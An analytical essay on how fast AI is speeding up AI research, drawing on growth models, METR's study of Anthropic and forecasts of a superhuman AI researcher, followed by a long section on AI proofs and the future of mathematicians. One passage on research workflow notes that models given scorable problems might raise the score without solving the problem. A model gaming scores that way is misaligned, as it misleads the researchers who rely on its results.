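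Each year, a growing workforce raises the growth rate of knowledge, g, by a proportion λn, and the loss of easy ideas lowers it by a proportion βg. Growth settles where the two balance, at g = λn/β. For example, if λ is 0.5, β is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 10 percent a year, growth in knowledge settles at 5 percent a year.

If AI raises u from 1 to 10 overnight and then stops improving, growth jumps by a factor of 10^λ, or about 3.2, to 15.8 percent. But the researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, and u no longer rises to make up for it. Growth therefore falls back towards λn/β, which does not depend on u.

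| Years after the jump | Annual growth of knowledge | Knowledge compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | the same |
| 10 | 8.5% | 1.9 times |
| 20 | 6.7% | 2.4 times |
| 40 | 5.5% | 2.9 times |
| In the long run | 5% | 3.2 times |

The faster growth is temporary, but the science ends up with 10^(λ/β) times the knowledge it would otherwise have had. That lead is permanent and equals 23 years of progress at the old rate.

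The outcome changes if uplift rises with knowledge. Let u = A^φ, where φ measures how much each advance speeds up the researchers. Steady growth is then λn/(β − λφ). With φ = 1, the invented science grows by 10 percent a year, twice its old rate, for as long as its workforce keeps expanding. With φ = 2, λφ equals β, and the growth rate rises by 5 percent of its value each year without limit. Once λφ exceeds β, the equation gives infinite knowledge in a finite time, which is 32 years with φ = 2.5. A real science would run out of equipment or electricity long before then, but a field where λφ exceeds β can keep accelerating even if nobody hires another researcher.

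### Why AI research differs from other sciences

Biologists use AI that other people build. If AI stalls, their tools stay as they are, and u stops rising once every laboratory has learned to use them. Biology gets something like the one-off speed-up in the table, spread over the years that adoption takes. A stall in AI is not evidence about how hard biological ideas are to find. If AI keeps improving, biologists' uplift rises for reasons outside biology. If that uplift doubled every two years, the invented science would grow by about 22 percent a year, and its growth would fall back towards 5 percent whenever AI stalled. Slow physical experiments would make the real gain smaller.

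In AI research, A is knowledge about how to build AI, so the field's own output determines u. A forecaster who assumes that AI will stall is therefore also assuming that falling returns outweigh automation in the equation, since companies will have used the best available AI to look for improvements and found hardly any. If Ana assumes a stall, she cannot consistently forecast that automated researchers will keep making AI much better, however much work they do.

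Her estimate of the feedback should also affect her probability of a stall. If she learns that each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one by more than she thought, she should expect faster progress if there is no stall, and lower her 40 percent chance of one. A stall caused by a war or a ban is different because it would cut off the inputs to research, and nobody would learn whether automation could have more than offset falling returns.

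### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the strength of this feedback comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

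METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gave an estimated speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

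Unreleased models that came after Claude Mythos Preview raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also don't fit the view that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos Preview in April and otherwise kept to its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue for that view from public models alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably had more influence when the acceleration began in late 2025. If so, AI alone would now make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times for all factors together. People still direct the work, and METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

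Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted evidence that includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, and the redacted topics fit that explanation. But an outsider would need the same information to check the 80 percent figure or to tell a one-off gain from a growing one.

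Redaction can matter a great deal, as two versions of an earlier document show. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a factor of two counts as a dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

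### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger uplift to researchers, and Cotra (2026) calculated its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on effective compute, and researchers can speed up only the part of its growth that comes from better algorithms. If algorithms and computation each supplied half of earlier progress, and computation keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

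Improving algorithms requires both research labor and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which corresponds to λ = 0.5 in the growth model. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labor, so making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much research labor.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic has been using up ideas at the faster pace for months, so it needs a larger uplift now than it did at the start. Cotra settles on an uplift of roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, and compares it to a researcher living through ten working days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since people in teams get in each other's way.

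The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress speeds up by a factor of k, and algorithms and computation had contributed equally to progress before the speed-up, the labor uplift is (2k − 1)², before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Uplift to research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
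| 1.7 (the part due to AI) | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 (the top of METR's plausible range) | 5 | 25 |

Squaring magnifies every error in the estimate of overall progress, so tenfold uplift is best read as "several times, possibly much more".

Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now estimate their own uplift at about twelvefold. That agrees with the calculation, but staff have probably overestimated before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, in which the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and Greenblatt guessed about 1.55 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If staff are still overestimating by the same factor, their true uplift is a little under fivefold. Under Cotra's assumptions, that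 would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that METR's figures imply.

Output counts have a similar weakness. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone.

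Experiments avoid the problem of self-reports, but who agrees to take part can skew their results. METR (2026) ran trials in which software developers worked with and without AI. In the later trial, developers were only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, but METR thinks this underestimates the speedup. Developers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it, and METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

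In a newer study design, every participant uses AI. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already added. This is good evidence that uplift was still rising in 2026, at least on this kind of task. But the study was a pilot with a single, easily scored task on which AI is unusually strong, and it measured hours of human attention rather than the time until the result was ready.

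A forecaster mainly needs to know whether uplift is still rising. In the growth model, a field can keep growing at twice its old steady rate only if uplift grows as fast as the workforce, so if research staff double every year, uplift must too. A tenfold uplift that stopped rising would make algorithms improve 3.2 times as fast at first, 1.9 times as fast after a year and 1.5 times as fast after two. Anthropic's pace during 2027 should therefore help show whether uplift is still rising, provided its computation keeps growing at about the same rate.

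### The forecasts that followed

METR's estimate changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other piece of evidence. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues' median dates for automating coding still ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland), with Halstead's at January 2029. By November 10, all the forecasters expected a harder milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, to arrive in 2027. They define it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

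They reached these dates by several methods. "Research taste" in the table is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's own estimates of uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
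| Keep only the runs of the group's full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The five methods give fairly similar dates, but they are not fully independent because they use the same few measurements from one company. If the 1.7 figure is too high, most of the dates move later. The February date deserves the least weight. Even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, so the method relies on a small set of unusual runs. Those runs may be accurate, or the model may contain a mistake that selecting among runs will not fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for such mistakes and reached no firm conclusion.

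Like the group's earlier forecasts, these assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. A technical stall is still possible under that assumption, so the forecasters have to allow for one in their probabilities. Someone who accepts a 60 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown, but thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, should put the overall chance at 45 percent.

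### Is the feedback strong enough?

Six weeks before METR published, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) argued that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. The disagreement is about whether progress will keep accelerating on its own.

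AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but Naam argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks and that large gains in output, such as lines of code, lead to much smaller gains in progress. Naam adds that ideas get harder to find, so companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. Better AI may therefore be necessary merely to stop progress from slowing. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

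Naam drew on a growth model like the one above. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) develop this kind of model in more detail in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Like Naam, they roughly estimate that the feedback is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. They also allow for the possibility that AI improves more on AI research benchmarks than at other valuable work, in which case a fast-rising benchmark score would be a poor guide to what AI will do for biology or the economy.

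METR's later study is the main answer to Naam's last point, although it was not written as a reply. It found an acceleration at one company, Anthropic. Naam could respond that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and that Anthropic may have been catching up with the frontier.

Naam and Cotra both start from the premise that new ideas are getting harder to find. Naam concludes that automation will struggle to keep progress going, while Cotra reasons that if progress has doubled anyway, the uplift must be very large. The arguments are compatible, and which matters more depends on whether the doubling is real and lasts.

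The growth model allows a rough comparison of Naam's and METR's estimates. If the feedback is a tenth to a fifth as strong as it would have to be to sustain itself, as Naam thought, λφ is between 0.1β and 0.2β, and steady growth is 1.11 to 1.25 times what it would be without feedback. The part of METR's estimated speed-up due to AI is 1.7. If that lasted, λφ would have to be about 0.41β. This suggests feedback two to four times as strong as Naam thought, but less than half as strong as self-sustaining feedback.

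This comparison is too simple because it treats φ as fixed and assumes that growth has settled at its new rate. If the speed-up is still building, or if each new model helps with a larger share of research than the last, the feedback could be, or could become, stronger than 0.41β. The pilot with Fable 5 gives some support for this. METR dates most of AI's contribution to the past year, so it would be unreasonable to treat 1.7 as a stable rate.

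In a July note on the same growth model, METR (2026) writes that the model's most uncertain part is the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who wrote the note, list ways an acceleration could fade. Data or computation might run short, or AI might become good at AI research without becoming good at much else. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any of these and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year.

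Even if AI did all the research, a fixed stock of chips would limit how many experiments could run at once, and training each new generation of AI could still take months. In 2025, Forethought, a research organization, expected both physical limits to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms can reduce the computing power and time that experiments and training runs need. Algorithms have brought such reductions before, but companies tend to use the savings for larger runs.

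Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer (the design behind current language models) arrive years apart, that most progress comes from patient trial and error, and that AI can do nearly all of that work while people set the direction. The growth model does not support the claim that acceleration would compound. If setting the direction takes 5 percent of a researcher's time and AI cannot speed it up, uplift can never exceed 20. Progress would be much faster for several years, as Anthropic expects, but the speed-up would start to fade as uplift neared that limit, unless AI also learned to choose its own problems.

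### What people would still do if progress stopped now

If AI models never improved beyond those of December 2026, researchers would still have very capable assistants, which are best at pursuing goals that somebody else has set. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

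AI can also carry out a whole research project if people can score the result. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of agents an AI safety problem: how well can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? Scores ranged from the weak model's own performance to that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between them in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. They proposed and ran every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

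AI is much less reliable at deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic reported that Claude still fell well short at choosing goals in both engineering and research, and that people were better at picking problems and recognizing dead ends. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November tests of judgment, models designed no evaluations that METR's staff could use and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

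Anthropic also has a more encouraging result, from 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It asked various models what they would do next, and had another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judge the suggestions. That copy rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. This suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step, but it doesn't show that they have better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. Choosing between whole projects may be harder to learn, because nobody finds out for months whether the choice was good.

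If progress stopped now, people would go on choosing problems and deciding how to score them, and they would have to decide which results to trust. METR found in early 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of automatic tests. Newer models probably do better.

The forecast that people will still choose research problems in 2030 is safe if AI progress stalls but much less safe if it continues. Anthropic points out that models once failed to explain jokes and later learned to, and expects that they may likewise learn research taste. That may take longer than progress in programming would suggest, because developers get little quick feedback on project choices to use in training.

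Even with frozen models, the division of work between researchers and AI would change somewhat. Suppose that choosing and judging take a tenth of a researcher's time and AI does everything else 50 times as fast. The researcher then works about 8.5 times as fast overall, and even a much faster AI could not raise that above 10 times. A laboratory would gain more by turning vague problems into ones that agents can score, as the human researchers did in April. The same models could then do more of the work, but they might learn to raise the score without solving the problem.

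## Mathematics with and without further progress

Mathematicians usually state a problem before they solve it, and a computer can often check the finished proof. AI does best on work like this, so mathematics gives an early view of a profession in which AI can do much of what people trained for. In 2026, mathematicians also made many forecasts about their own future, and AI improved so quickly that some were out of date within months.

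### From lemmas to the Riemann hypothesis

In February, eleven mathematicians ran a test called First Proof. They took ten lemmas, minor results that serve as steps towards a larger theorem, from papers they had not yet released, and gave anyone, including AI companies, a week to prove them with AI. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model seemed to prove five and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Together, AI systems solved as many as eight, at least in part. In the team's own trials, the best public models had proved only two, and people who linked several models to catch mistakes proved one more. The systems also produced thousands of pages of wrong proofs, some with the error hidden in a tedious calculation.

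In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had expected a known arrangement of points to be nearly the best possible, but the model found a better one using algebraic number theory. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be run in reverse. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) on August 1. On September 8, it announced that its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems worth $1 million each.

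On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI fully solved 63 percent of these problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6 percent of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost per result was about eleven times higher, which is still cheap for a research paper.

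One of the October results was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a standard estimate by at most about √n. The October proof gave a weaker limit of about n^(7/8). Ignoring smaller factors, the maximum error for primes up to ten quadrillion is 100 trillion under the October limit and 100 million under the hypothesis.

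The full proof came on November 20. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with Claude to produce 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers the next day. According to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier.

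Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products of entries, but in the determinant half of them have a minus sign. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an n × n grid grows only as a fixed power of n, and the proofs establish that the permanent requires more than that. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the proved minimum for the permanent is still well below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method.

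### How forecasts about mathematicians aged

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that AI had done better on First Proof than he expected. He then wrote that AI was very likely "bigger than the computer", as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported in April. He still expected to be doing the best work of his life in five years, because he would have such good tools. AI's proofs over the following nine months do not count against that forecast, because it rests on Litt's view that a mathematician's job is to understand things, not on AI being bad at proving them.

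In the same month, it seemed that subtly wrong proofs might soon overwhelm the people who had to check them, because the models' mistakes were so hard to find. That worry had weakened by October, when 42 percent of the problems in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof. Aaronson observed in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, though several without one had failed. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but for the October result on primes that statement was only nine lines long.

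*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which appeared on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website in August, held that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians." It argued that AI's results so far were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques, and that none had required an extensive new theory. Its examples included Claude's attempt, published by Anthropic that month, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis three months later.

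The claim no longer holds as a comparison of how well AI and people solve stated problems. Counterexamples made up only 21 percent of the October results, and no mathematician has a record like that of the autumn's models. It is less clear whether AI has built a new theory. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet what new ideas it contains. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP seem to combine a difficult compression step with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book."

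The August essay, whose full title ends with "at least not yet", included a guess that AI capable of truly novel mathematics would arrive sooner rather than later. A student who remembered only the essay's comparison and chose a career based on it would have mistaken a description of August's models for a forecast. Experts who did make forecasts also expected slower progress than occurred. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

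Opinions about jobs also changed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that in April, nobody its reporter had spoken to thought AI would replace mathematicians. In September, the mathematician Ken Ono told students at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Ono had left academia for an AI start-up, so he had reasons to expect a lot from AI. Neither view has been proved wrong yet, because mathematics departments have had only months to react.

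### Papers, hiring and training in a stall

Two forecasts made two months apart differ on how much mathematics would change if AI progress stalled. In early August, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, which drew on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, concluded that the field would keep its basic structure if progress stopped then. Mathematicians would concentrate on what AI was bad at, such as novel ideas, and use it to speed up routine work. On October 5, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote that even if progress stopped that day, nobody could practice mathematics in the old way. Part of the difference is emphasis, since mathematicians could change how they work and still keep their departments and journals. But AI was also more capable by October, as the solution of a Millennium problem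 in the interim had shown.

*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) argues that a good paper is now weaker evidence in hiring that its author is a good mathematician, because models can already produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. Suppose that 80 percent of strong applicants for a post used to have a paper of a certain quality, compared with only 10 percent of weak ones. Having such a paper then multiplied an applicant's odds of being strong by eight. If AI raises those shares to 95 and 80 percent, the paper multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Even if AI progress stalled, papers would lose more of their value as evidence as more applicants learned to use existing models.

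One proposal is for hiring committees and graduate programs to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work. These take much longer to assess than a list of publications, and they favor people who perform well in front of an audience. But an applicant cannot easily hand a two-hour conversation at a blackboard to an AI model. The German mathematician Moritz Kassmann has also called for new standards. He said that until the end of August, universities treated being first to prove a theorem as the main measure for hiring and promotion, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

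A stall would not solve the problem of training either. Supervisors traditionally give students tractable problems to develop their skills, and AI can now solve many of these. In a survey this autumn, one young mathematician recalled getting a first paper and a mentor because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could do them now, but the respondent wanted supervisors to keep giving such projects to students. If AI stalls, that is good advice even for a department interested only in results, because some of those students will learn to do what AI can't. If AI keeps improving, students may never reach work that they can do better than AI, and departments would have to justify the projects by what students come to understand.

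If no better models arrived, mathematicians might work with today's models for years in the way Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did for a paper they posted on November 23. The paper presents a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and the three researchers checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

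In a stall, some problems would probably still need a human solver. After the Navier-Stokes result, Aaronson wrote that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. That may be too pessimistic if progress stalled. OpenAI's October release covered fewer than a tenth of the problems its model had tried. More computation would solve some of the others, as would November's models, but a person might be the first to solve some of the rest.

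Etingof and Gerovitch also give several reasons to expect that society will keep employing mathematicians. Some of these reasons depend much more than others on how AI develops.

| Reason to expect jobs | If no better model is built | If models keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| People must formulate and rank questions | Holds, since AI is still weak at judging research | Holds only if people want to pursue questions of their own |
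| Students want human teachers, and universities change slowly | Holds | Probably holds for years |
| Donors have reserved endowments for mathematics | Holds | Holds, but covers only some posts |
| Mathematics will have more applications, for instance in AI safety | Holds, since theorems are now cheap | Uncertain, because AI may do most of the applying |
| Mathematicians who leave academia find good jobs | Weaker than before, since AI already does much analytical work | May fail, along with other analytical jobs |

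### If AI learns to choose problems and build theories

Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July, expects mathematicians to supply new theories and frameworks while AI works out the technical details. As AI gets stronger, he says, people will redefine what counts as a detail. Mathematicians did something similar when they stopped regarding long calculations as research once computers could do them. Deng's forecast would hold if AI progress stalled, but if AI keeps improving, it requires that people always find some part of research that they do better than AI.

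Jacob Tsimerman, who won the same prize and then joined OpenAI's safety team, doubts that they will. He is confident that AI will very soon be far better than people at everything professional mathematicians now do. To those who think AI will never build theories, he replies that people once said it would never do mathematics, and later that it might win contests but would never do research. Those earlier mistakes are a good reason to distrust the new prediction, though theory-building may be harder to learn because mathematicians can take decades to find out whether a new definition was fruitful. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought in August that the evidence was consistent with either a ceiling on AI's originality or continued progress. The autumn's proofs make a low ceiling less likely, but they answered questions that people had asked.

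The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Math after AI*, warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently unable to pose problems, write explanations or build theories will be disappointed, so his case for human mathematicians does not rely on AI's limits. He thinks a society that wants to control powerful AI will need educated people, which makes teaching as important as ever. He also argues that nobody can predict which research will prove useful. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that number theory and relativity had no use in war, but cryptography now uses number theory and satellite navigation uses relativity. Because such benefits take decades to appear, Barak says, we could not soon verify that communities of AI researchers follow their curiosity as well as human ones do, and it would be unwise to replace people with them.

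Barak's argument about curiosity matters more if models keep improving. If no better model were ever built, the argument would hardly be needed, because people would still be better at choosing what to study. Better models cannot shorten the decades it takes for results to show whether a problem was well chosen, so even an AI with excellent taste in problems would take a long time to prove it. This supports keeping some human mathematicians as insurance but does not establish how many. A ministry short of money could also reply that it cannot verify the value of the human researchers' choices any sooner. Barak's argument about education becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful, because there is more to control. He adds that curiosity-driven research is good in itself. Whether that is true does not depend on what AI can do, but somebody has to be willing to pay for the research.

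Barak rejects the mathematician Max Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", under which departments would reserve some posts for people who avoid AI. A university could keep such posts whether AI progress stalls or continues. But Barak objects that anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics cannot ignore what AI discovers. This objection already applies to AI's theorems from 2026, and it would get stronger as models improve.

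*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) is about who decides what mathematics is for. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, observes that a mathematician who proved a hard theorem used not to have to explain why it mattered. Now that machines can produce proofs in bulk, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions deserve attention. Braverman regards this as part of the job, though outsiders may accuse them of moving the goalposts. He compares them to appraisers, whom nobody would blame for lowering the price of gold if someone discovered how to make it cheaply. AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but it cannot decide what matters to them.

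Proofs are already easy to produce, so Braverman's argument applies in full even if AI stalls. Its core also holds if AI keeps improving, because it is about whose values count, and a person can decide what she enjoys even if someone else is a better judge of quality. Justifying a salaried profession on this basis is harder. Braverman answers that a community's judgments are credible only if many of its members actively do mathematics. He puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at only about 8,000, so keeping them would not cost much.

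He also wants mathematically trained people throughout government and industry, so that society does not defer blindly to machines. The need for them would grow as AI took on more decisions, but deference would also become more tempting if AI's advice were nearly always right. People might keep the formal right to choose but almost never use it. Mathematical training would protect against this only if those who had it could still judge AI's work, which depends on whether people can understand the proofs.

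### What young mathematicians expect

Most of the people quoted so far have secure careers. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 people who do not, from nearly 60 institutions. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Most were based in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics. The survey ran from September 17, nine days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, to October 8, but almost everyone answered before OpenAI's release of October 6.

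*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 69.9 percent of respondents said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9 percent said they had become more likely. It also reports that 76 percent expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job and 7 percent expected it to make it easier.

A student whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 percent would have given the same answer as one whose chance fell from 90 to 10 percent, so the survey does not show that 70 percent plan to leave. The form also spread through email lists and word of mouth, so anxious people may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. But it was taken too early to capture the effects of the October release or the November proofs, which may have discouraged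 more people.

The question did not specify how AI would progress, and the written comments suggest that respondents made different assumptions. One feared that a university would rather buy a professor $2,000 of AI use than pay a postdoc $40,000 a year. An administrator could make that choice with today's models, so the danger would remain even if progress stalled. Another respondent worried less about getting a tenure-track post than about what value a mathematician would add five or ten years into it, which depends much more on whether AI keeps improving. A third thought AI might equally well increase the demand for mathematicians, because keeping up with its results would take more of them.

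DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents would not want to stay if "proof digestion" became the main creative work. The term covers everything between formally checking a proof and the community understanding it deeply, such as talks, surveys and textbooks. If AI progress stalls, digestion will probably take up more of the working day, but mathematicians will still choose problems and build theories. Digestion becomes the main creative work only if AI gets good at those tasks too, and by then AI might also be good at explaining. Brandenberger and colleagues could have separated these worries by asking respondents for conditional forecasts.

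A student deciding now whether to start a doctorate has to think about the job market of the mid-2030s, after perhaps five years of study and several as a postdoc. If she assumes a stall, she can expect universities to want people who choose good problems, speak well about mathematics and know how to use the models. If she assumes AI keeps improving at its recent rate, she cannot count on being better than AI at any part of research by then. In that case, a doctorate would still make sense if she wanted to teach or valued the understanding for its own sake, but not if she was counting on being needed to prove theorems.

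Worse prospects in mathematics are a reason to leave the field only if another career looks better under the same assumption about AI progress. Suppose someone in mathematics puts her chance of a satisfying career there at 50 percent if AI progress stalls and 20 percent if it continues, and her chance in medicine at 40 and 30 percent. Mathematics is then the better choice only if she thinks a stall is more likely than not. If medicine offered the better chance in both cases, she would not need to forecast AI progress to choose.

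She can also put off part of the decision. If AI progress stalled now, she would probably know by about the end of 2028, roughly two years into a doctorate, and she would lose much less by leaving then than after a second postdoc. Until then, she would benefit from a supervisor who discusses mathematics with students. DeepTech reports that one complaint in the survey was that supervisors now answer students' questions by telling them to ask AI.

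## Explaining results that machines have found

Even if machines prove the theorems, people may still have to explain them. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that researchers will need years to read the ten results OpenAI published in August, relate them to the rest of the field and teach them. This is a forecast about AI as well as about people, and judging it requires separating four things that used to arrive more or less together.

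A result is correct if its proof is valid, whether or not anyone has checked it. It is checked once a person or a program has gone through every step of the proof. An exposition is an account from which a trained reader could learn why the result holds. If the exposition succeeds, the reader understands the result and can put the idea in their own words or use it on another problem.

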